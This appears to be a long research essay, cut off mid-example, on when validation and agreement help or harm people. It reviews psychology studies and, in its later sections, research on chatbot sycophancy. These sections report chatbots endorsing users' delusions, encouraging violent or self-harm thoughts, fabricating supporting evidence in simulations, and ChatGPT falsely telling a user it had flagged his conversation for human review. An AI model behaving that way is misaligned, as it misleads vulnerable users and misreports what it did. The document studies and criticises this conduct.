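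Wood and colleagues had about 17 students in each of their four groups. If the statement raises the mood of people with high self-esteem and lowers that of people with low self-esteem by the same amount, each effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting this pattern. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people, so this is a large effect to expect from four minutes of repeating a sentence. If Flynn and Bordieri's first sample divided just as evenly, it had the same chance of detecting effects of about 0.4 standard deviations.

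So the replication would very probably have found effects as large as the original experiment needed to detect them, if they existed. A much smaller reversal could exist, but neither study was large enough to detect one reliably.

A small study that does reach statistical significance also tends to overstate the effect, because only a large estimate can pass the test. This is one reason replications often fail. According to Replication Index, a website about the reliability of research, only 25% of the significant social psychology results tested in a large replication project published in 2015 held up.

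Affirmations may still help on average. *The complex science of positive affirmations, and why they occasionally backfire* (Fraser, 2026) describes a 2025 review of 67 studies that found a small benefit for how people viewed themselves and connected with others. This average cannot rule out harm to a minority, but the evidence for that harm is now weak.

### Emotional debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, a survivor goes over a traumatic event in a single session soon after it happens. Clinicians hoped it would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and remain on alert.

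The first sign that the effect of debriefing might depend on the survivor came from a trial at a hospital in Oxford. Researchers randomly assigned 106 people admitted after road accidents to debriefing or no debriefing. Most sessions took place within 24 to 48 hours and lasted about an hour. A researcher reviewed the accident with the patient in detail, encouraged them to express their emotions, and stressed the value of talking about the experience instead of suppressing it.

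Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed up 61 of the patients three years later. They divided these patients by how severe their intrusive memories and avoidance had been just after the accident, counting roughly the top quarter as high. Debriefing made no difference to patients with low initial scores. Patients with high initial scores recovered without debriefing but still had symptoms if they had received it. The interaction between initial score and debriefing was statistically significant (F(1,56) = 4.29, P = 0.043). By a standard conversion, it accounted for about 7% of the variation in symptoms that the other factors left unexplained.

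That interaction depended on only about 17 patients with high scores. Those who received debriefing also happened to have worse injuries, and after adjustment for this, the effect of debriefing remained only at or near statistical significance. The debriefed group also reported more pain and a poorer physical recovery after three years, and these harms did not seem to depend on initial scores.

Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, ran a larger trial in Amsterdam that tested two parts of debriefing separately. They randomly assigned 236 adults who had recently been through an assault or accident to three groups. In emotional debriefing, 76 people recounted in detail the event and the feelings that went with it. In educational debriefing, 79 people described their symptoms and received advice on coping, but did not recount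 the event and their feelings in detail. The other 81 had no debriefing. The sessions took place about two weeks after the event because the researchers thought earlier debriefing might be more harmful.

Interviewers who did not know which group a person was in scored PTSD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 68. Six weeks after the session, the averages were 14.4 with emotional debriefing, 11.9 with educational debriefing and 10.5 with neither. By six months they had fallen to 10.2, 9.3 and 9.6. The overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

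The researchers then looked at the 59 people who started with at least two symptoms of high arousal, such as sleeping badly or startling easily. At six weeks, those who received emotional debriefing had significantly more PTSD symptoms than similar people who had not been debriefed (P = 0.005 for the interaction). The paper does not give average scores for this subgroup, so the size of the harm is unclear. The researchers found no such difference at two weeks or six months, and none for educational debriefing.

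Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that reliving the event activates the body's stress response so strongly in these people that it interferes with how they store the memory. It may also make them feel less able to cope. Either effect could keep arousal high when it would otherwise have settled. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure arousal during the sessions. Mayou and colleagues call the mechanism unclear and suggest instead that the advice to talk about the accident may have led patients to dwell on it.

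The two trials agree only in part. In Oxford, intrusive memories and avoidance predicted which patients were harmed, but in Amsterdam only high arousal did. The harm lasted three years in Oxford but had disappeared by six months in Amsterdam. Sijbrandij and colleagues wonder whether their repeated assessment interviews helped all three groups recover.

The Amsterdam result is also statistically weak, as most interaction results are. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation. With only a quarter of participants in the high-arousal group, the chance of detecting an interaction that large was roughly 23%. Three types of symptom, two kinds of debriefing and three follow-ups also make 18 possible comparisons on the PTSD score alone, which raises the risk of a chance result. A simple correction would require a P value below 0.003.

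Even if both results are right, the less distressed survivors gained nothing measurable from debriefing, so the results do not show a reversal. A Cochrane review of the trials, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, found no evidence that a single session is useful for prevention, and one trial in which it raised the risk of PTSD at one year. The review concludes that compulsory debriefing should cease. Stopping it for everyone protects anyone it harms and, on this evidence, takes no known benefit from the others, so nobody has to identify the vulnerable survivors first. The review does suggest screening survivors to find those who need treatment, and Mayou and colleagues likewise recommend practical support for everyone and proven therapy for people whose problems persist.

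### Inflated praise and harder tasks

The strongest case for a reversal comes from an experiment comparing two kinds of praise that differed by one word. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, call praise inflated when it includes a word that signals a very positive evaluation, such as "incredibly" or "perfect." An assistant gives inflated praise by this definition when it calls a routine draft brilliant, as ChatGPT's GPT-4o did for a time in 2025.

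The researchers recruited 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum. Each child filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and copied a Van Gogh painting of roses. The researchers pretended that a professional painter was examining the drawing in another room. Each child then received, at random, a note that said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", one that said "You made a beautiful drawing!", or one with no praise.

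Next, the children chose what to draw from four pairs of pictures, each with an easy and a difficult version. The experimenter told them that they might make many mistakes on the difficult pictures but would learn a lot. On average, the children chose about two difficult pictures out of four, and neither kind of praise significantly changed this average.

Compared with modest praise, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer difficult pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose more, so the average across all children hid both effects. The interaction between praise and self-esteem was statistically significant (F(2,234) = 4.49, P = 0.012) and accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. When children received no praise, self-esteem had no detectable link with their choices.

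The analysis also found that inflated praise reduced the choice of difficult pictures among children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average self-esteem, and increased it among those more than 0.5 above. These points are about 1.9 and 2.6 on the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 3, so even the "low" point is above the middle of the scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 10% of the children, or about eight in each group, would fall below the lower point. The analysis used the trend across all the children, but few had scores low enough to confirm the harm at low self-esteem.

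Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard for next time. A child who is told they did "incredibly" well may feel expected to do so again. A confident child may treat this as a chance to show what they can do, while a child who fears failure can avoid the test by choosing an easy picture. Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) argue in *Parental praise and children's exploration* that modest praise acknowledges a performance without setting a high standard for the next one, so it may be safer for children who fear failure.

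The museum experiment tested two other explanations and found no support for either. Children with low self-esteem did not find the inflated note less sincere, and they did not take it as a sign that the painter thought they had little ability. But the researchers did not ask the children what standard they felt they had to meet, so the proposed mechanism remains an inference.

Adults tend to give inflated praise to the children it may discourage. When 712 adults, mostly parents, wrote praise for imaginary children, they inflated 33% of it for children with low self-esteem and 18% for children with high self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues then filmed 114 parents giving their own children math exercises at home, and again the children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise. The researchers expected such children to cherish the praise even while it made them avoid challenges.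 If so, the children's approval would not reveal the problem.

Some harm from praise may be more general. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) followed 120 pairs of parents and children and found that inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. If the praise caused this, its long-term effect could be bad even for children whom it encourages at first. But the researchers did not assign the praise, and parents may inflate their praise because they notice a child losing confidence. In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*, an experiment by Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues found that praise for a child's personal qualities, such as "You're great!", made children feel ashamed after a failure, especially those with low self-esteem.

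Of these experiments, only the one on inflated praise still supports a reversal, and only for a narrow outcome. It measured whether children chose easy or difficult pictures a few minutes after receiving one note from a stranger. Choosing an easy picture once does a child no obvious harm, and the experiment did not test whether repeated inflated praise reduces learning. A convincing follow-up would recruit many more children with low self-esteem, state the expected reversal in advance, and track what the children attempt and learn over a school year.

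## Validating a distressed person and validating a forming delusion

Validation, unlike inflated praise, is an established part of psychological treatment. It is central to dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a leading treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behavior, in which therapists combine validation with work on changing behavior. Suppose a patient says, "My sister didn't call back. She hates me, and I cried all night." The therapist can reply that anyone who thought they had lost a sister would cry. This validates the patient's sadness and crying but leaves open whether her sister hates her, which the therapist can question later.

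Kuo and colleagues review experiments that compare validating people's distress with dismissing it. In one, by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students received validating or invalidating feedback during stressful math tasks. Students who received invalidating feedback had more negative feelings and their heart rates rose. Those who received validating feedback had no significant change in negative feelings, and their heart rates fell.

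This comparison cannot show whether validation helps or invalidation hurts, so Greville-Harris and colleagues added a group that received neutral feedback. Validated participants did not differ significantly from this group, but invalidated participants had higher heart rates. Much of the benefit of validation may come just from not dismissing what someone feels.

Even the harm of invalidation is uncertain. Kuo and colleagues also tested an invalidating message, which said that only 10% of others had reported the same strongest emotion. Students then rated their mood more than a point higher on a ten-point scale, while the validating message made no significant difference on average. They suspect that the invalidating message surprised the students or came as a relief after the upsetting script.

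They also suggest why validating fear did less for students who had trouble managing their emotions. Hearing that others are afraid too may seem to confirm that the threat is real. If so, a frightened person could take validation of their fear as agreement with the belief behind it.

### How agreement can strengthen a suspicion

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and can also occur in mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a user and a chatbot can build a false belief together. Folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

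Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his team went to lunch without him and that it felt intentional. The chatbot agrees that this sounds like deliberate exclusion. The user is now more confident, so he mentions a meeting he wasn't invited to and asks whether his manager is involved. The chatbot bases its next answer on the whole conversation, which now includes its own agreement, and calls the manager's behavior suspicious too.

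Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 such conversations, all starting with the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly larger (0.450).

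The simulation assumes that a language model responds to agreement roughly as a person would. The researchers also told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions, because they assumed such manners could develop during long conversations. The results show that the loop can occur between two copies of a model, but not how often it occurs in people. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

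They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because such people tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. But they think the same loop affects other people more subtly, which would mean that it harms them too, but less.

### A rational user can spiral too

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user with no psychological weaknesses. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

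In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided about whether they are. In each round she voices an opinion at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes up evidence if it has to. The user assumes that every answer is impartial.

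Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the belief it supports by 60/40, or 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs odds of 99 to 1. Seeing eleven more pieces for the false belief than against it gives odds of about 86 to 1, and seeing twelve more gives about 130 to 1, so she needs twelve. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever reaches that difference is (40/60)¹², or about 0.8%.

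Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every answer was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users reached that level of certainty than with an impartial chatbot.

A ban on false statements helped but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. If the user voices the false belief, a chatbot that always looks for support can truthfully supply it when at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that belief, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the true belief, it reports evidence against it only when both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the next true fact the chatbot reports is more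 likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it.

The researchers also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. She was much harder to mislead, especially when the chatbot was very sycophantic, because she could easily detect its bias. But moderate sycophancy still increased her risk of a false belief. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

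In the model, the user has no other source of information, such as a friend or a doctor. The user's belief also differs from a clinical delusion, because enough impartial evidence would change her mind. So the model can explain how someone becomes confident of something false, but not why the belief would resist evidence.

No user in the model has a disorder. Identical users end up believing opposite things because of chance events early in the conversation, and sycophancy puts all of them at greater risk. Giving each piece of evidence double weight adds a tendency to jump to conclusions. The user then needs only six more pieces of evidence for the false belief than against it to become 99% sure of it, which would happen about 9% of the time even with an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot puts such a user in more danger, but she is also more likely to have reached the false belief without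 one.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

According to an article by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, at first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the future of the world depended.

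Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, analyzed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes beliefs that went far beyond mathematics. ChatGPT led Brooks to think he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the National Security Agency.

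Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT told him more than fifty times that it was. This resembles the forty messages about the mole, but ChatGPT's answers to Brooks were false, so checking even one of them could have revealed the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks eventually suspected ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but he continued to spiral.

Adler also ran automated classifiers, which OpenAI had developed with MIT, on part of the transcripts, a sample of 200 messages according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These figures do not measure how much each message changed his mind.

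Brooks got out of the delusion partly by asking a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, for its opinion. Disagreeing may have been easier for Gemini because it had not written any of the earlier messages. Longreads (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of Anthropic's Claude, said chatbots can have trouble recognizing when a long conversation has become absurd.

ChatGPT kept telling Brooks what he wanted to hear even after he had rejected the delusion. When he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it said it had flagged the conversation for human review. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could not do this.

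The case is evidence that people with no known mental illness can also be at risk. But a person can be vulnerable without a diagnosis. Nolan (2025) reports in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in *Fortune*'s Chinese edition, that Brooks later worried he had a disorder nobody had noticed.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Many of these people came from a support group. A language model labeled each message for 28 features, such as whether a user expressed a delusion. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample.

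More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn one update to that model for, among other things, "validating doubts, fueling anger." But the researchers defined sycophancy broadly, counting both telling users that their ideas had historic or cosmic significance and summarizing what users had said to show understanding, which good therapists also do. The overall figure therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbots confirmed a false belief.

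*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on almost the same logs, does measure endorsement of delusions separately. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs.

Moore and colleagues also recorded chatbots' responses to users' feelings separately from their responses to users' plans. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. Chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind these thoughts in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%, so they acknowledged the feelings without discouraging violence in at least 42.9%. They encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, although another passage in the paper gives 17%. In response to the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots acknowledged the feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm in 56.4%, and encouraged or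 facilitated it in 9.9%.

Moore and colleagues note that acknowledging the pain behind a suicidal thought can help a patient. The danger came from what the chatbots added to that acknowledgment or left out.

Mehta and colleagues used the order of the messages to examine who influenced whom. They compared a statistical model in which the chatbot only echoed the user's delusions with one in which it also influenced the user. The second fit the logs much better. A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

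Overall, the strongest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This effect halved after about two and a half chatbot messages, but new delusional messages often renewed it before it faded. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. This suggests that testing only a chatbot's first reply to a delusion would miss much of the danger.

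Still, one message can predict another without causing it. Someone whose mania is getting worse may write increasingly delusional messages whatever the chatbot says, and its replies may reflect the change sooner. An experiment could settle this, but deliberately reinforcing people's delusions would be unethical. The logs also come only from people who reported harm, so they cannot show how often chatbots agreed with strange ideas and no harm followed.

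### Psychiatric records and case reports

Hospital records cover a much broader group of patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark and found mentions of chatbots in the notes of 126. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 whose main problem was delusions. They also identified 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

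Chatbot use was not always harmful, even among psychiatric patients. But the two numbers don't measure the balance of harm and benefit, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and may have been more likely to record problems than benefits.

A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians there began the study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. According to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the study by Lee (2026), the researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of them, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that were already present. In just three, the chatbot seemed to trigger symptoms where there had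 been none.

Seventeen of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. A new delusion may still be open to influence, which would make agreement especially dangerous then. However, the comparison group was small, and doctors may question new patients more closely about what happened before they became ill. The study also cannot show that the same agreement helped other people.

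Individual case reports describe the order of events in more detail. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to personal matters. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

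Østergaard sees this as support for the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The timing fits, but mania often begins in young adults with no previous illness. Spending more and more hours with a chatbot could also be an early symptom of mania.

In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have been a maintenance factor, helping to keep the delusion going. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports another case, in which clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

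None of these reports can show how many of the patients would have become ill anyway. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 10,000 of them develops psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Then 70,000 would become ill each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would probably discuss their delusions with it. Chandra and colleagues report that a support organization had documented almost 300 cases, which is far too few to show an increase. That number doesn't rule out an increase either, because most cases probably never reach such an organization.

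A better test would compare rates of new psychosis in similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or before and after a company makes its model less agreeable. Until someone does this, the transcripts are good evidence that chatbots endorse delusions, but weaker evidence of how much the endorsement affects users.

### Validating the feeling without confirming the belief

Agreement can feed a delusion, but Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting one is often ineffective. They cite Arnold and Vakhrusheva, who urge therapists to resist the "negation reflex." One reason may be that contradiction is invalidating as DBT defines it, which means telling someone that they are wrong about their own experience. Saying "Nobody is plotting against you" does this to a person who feels surrounded by enemies.

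Gemini's disagreement helped Brooks, but he had asked for a second opinion, so he probably had doubts already. Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened when chatbots refused to endorse a delusion or corrected it, so their results cannot show which kinds of disagreement work.

A chatbot can validate a user's feeling without confirming or disputing his belief. To the user whose team went to lunch without him, it could reply, "Being left out hurts. I can't tell from this why they didn't ask you. Is there someone on the team you trust enough to ask?" The question also points him to a person who might know the answer.

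Validation seems to help a distressed person and harm a person with a forming delusion partly because the word covers two behaviors: telling someone that their hurt makes sense, and telling someone that their suspicion is correct. Separating the two removes much of the apparent reversal. An assistant could respond to both people in the same way if it validated their feelings and confirmed their beliefs only as far as the evidence supports them.

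There could still be a reversal if confirming an unsupported suspicion served ordinary users better than this reply does. An ordinary user might enjoy having someone take his side, then forget the matter by the next day. But he might also treat his colleagues coldly over something they never intended. Nobody appears to have compared the two replies in both kinds of user, so the case against a reversal rests only on reasoning.

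Fear is the most likely exception. Someone who thinks his colleagues are poisoning his food may take "It makes sense that you're scared" as agreement. The evidence for this is thin, since Kuo and colleagues found a smaller benefit in students, not harm. Still, "It must be frightening to feel unsafe at work" is less risky because it leaves open whether the danger is real.

Some alarming beliefs are true. A woman who writes that her former partner is following her may be in real danger, and a reply that treats her account as only a feeling could discourage her from seeking help. Another woman might write the same message because of a delusion. When the evidence is unclear, the assistant can take the fear seriously, ask what the user has seen, and encourage her to contact someone who can check whether she is being followed and help keep her safe.

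## Agreement in everyday quarrels, where harm may be general

Being told that you are right may be bad for most people, not just those with a forming delusion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for disputes between people. If the paper is right, an assistant doesn't need to know a user's state before deciding whether to take their side in a quarrel.

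### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers first measured how often 11 models validated users' actions. A language model classified each answer as explicit approval, explicit disapproval or neither. The score was the share of approvals among the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers (Reddit commenters and newspaper columnists) approved 39% of the time, and the models about 87%.

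Cheng and colleagues say that, across all their tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, since 87% is more than twice 39%. The score also leaves out answers that took no clear side. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests. When they counted explicit approvals as a share of all answers, two of the 11 models no longer approved more often than people.

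Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable." A model that answered at random would also have sided with about half the posters, so the advice requests are better evidence of a bias toward the user.

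### Three experiments on being told you are right

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one, a man staying at his brother's home for Christmas tells his family that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read one of two randomly assigned answers. The affirming answer said that the man had been thoughtful and was not in the wrong. The critical answer said that he was in the wrong and should have waited.

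In the first experiment, participants who read the affirming answer rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 1.45 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. In the second experiment, these differences were about 1.5 points and 1 point, respectively. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

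The first experiment also separated agreement from warmth. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendlier tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the verdict mattered much more than the tone. Training a model to be warm may still be harmful, because such training can change the verdict too.

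In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the answer came from a person. These participants trusted the answer more, but its effect on their judgment was about the same.

In the third experiment, the researchers recruited 800 people who had been through a conflict very similar to one of four situations, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Each participant discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half. Both versions were polite and empathic.

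Participants who talked to the affirming version felt about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training on users' approval would therefore tend to reward agreement.

Few participants seemed to notice that the chatbot was biased. In their written impressions, 7% of those with the affirming version and 8% of those with the critical version called it objective or unbiased. This is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference, because the researchers did not ask about objectivity directly and more than 90% of participants did not mention it.

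### The missing neutral answer

These experiments compared affirming responses with critical ones, so they cannot show which of the two changed people's minds. The affirming responses may have made people self-righteous, or the critical ones may have made them feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as agreement.

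In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from its answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot instead of the neutral one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the effect they found.

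It is also unclear whether all the participants in the live experiment who became less willing to apologize owed an apology. The forum had judged the people in the imagined disputes to be wrong, so an apology was probably appropriate there. For the live conversations, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either person might have a reasonable case, and the critical version blamed the user every time.

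Participants rated the conversation immediately after it ended, and the researchers then told them that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologized or how the relationship fared.

### Does agreement affect everyone alike?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of affirmation varied with participants' age, gender, race, personality, attitude to AI or experience with it. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only one significant difference. In the first experiment, affirmation made people with a more positive attitude to AI feel even more in the right. This difference did not recur in the live experiment. They conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible.

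The analysis could detect only large differences between people. According to the preprint, the study was meant to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 800 participants. By a standard calculation, 400 people in each condition give only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect that small, and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.2. For the same 80% chance of detecting a difference in the effect between two equal halves of the sample, such as men and women, that difference would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations.

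In the live experiment, that is about three-quarters of a point on the willingness-to-repair scale, more than the average effect. Affirmation could have lowered willingness by 0.7 points in one half and 0.3 in the other, and the analysis would probably have missed the difference.

A reversal between two halves of the participants would have been easier to find, because it requires a gap of about a full point. A reversal in a small group could easily go unnoticed. If 5% of participants responded differently, that group would include only about 40 people, and their response would have to differ from everyone else's by about 1.7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

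The correction for multiple tests may also have hidden a real difference. In both the first experiment and the live one, each point on the scale of attitudes to AI was associated with a further drop of about 0.2 points in willingness to repair. Neither result was significant after correction, but the two estimates are similar enough to justify a follow-up. Even if the pattern is real, it may mean only that people who like AI are affected more strongly in the same direction.

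Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that affirmation can influence people with no known vulnerability, but much less evidence about the user states that matter in a clinic. Their personality questionnaire included neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, but their analysis did not cover mental illness, self-esteem or experience of abuse.

### Other experiments on agreement

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants first gave their view on a subject such as gun control and said how certain they were of it (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, raised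 their opinion of themselves. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, and models instructed to agree or disagree had an effect only sometimes.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment in which about 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much money to invest. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning.

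Even so, this chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. It also made answers more accurate on problems with a correct solution. Of 249 experts asked to predict the effect, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. A chatbot can favor the user's view and still mention something the user had overlooked.

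More sycophancy reduced this benefit. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to boost users' confidence in their leaning, 77% of its considerations favored that leaning. The chatbot no longer brought people significantly closer together, but it did not make their choices more extreme than they were without advice. These decisions also differ from a quarrel, in which the user may be angry and the chatbot gets only one side of the story.

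Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, however, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. People may like some agreement without wanting more than they already get.

The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent as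 much time with other people. The two groups did not differ in emotional well-being.

The effects on the trial's main outcomes did not vary with how strong participants' social ties were, how agreeable they were, or how much they trusted AI advice. This is consistent with a small harm shared by most users. But satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three weeks is a short time in a friendship or marriage.

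### Who might gain from being told they are right

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes accounts from people who valued ChatGPT's sycophantic agreement as emotional support in hard times, or as a way to explore ideas without being judged. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that praise from AI may at first strengthen people's belief in their abilities, but lead to overconfidence if it continues. The users' accounts have no comparison group, and the proposal is theoretical.

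A person in an abusive relationship who doubts herself has more to gain. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She refused, and he said that if she loved him, she would have nothing to hide. She asks a chatbot to help her write an apology that promises to do what he says and adds that "it's all my fault."

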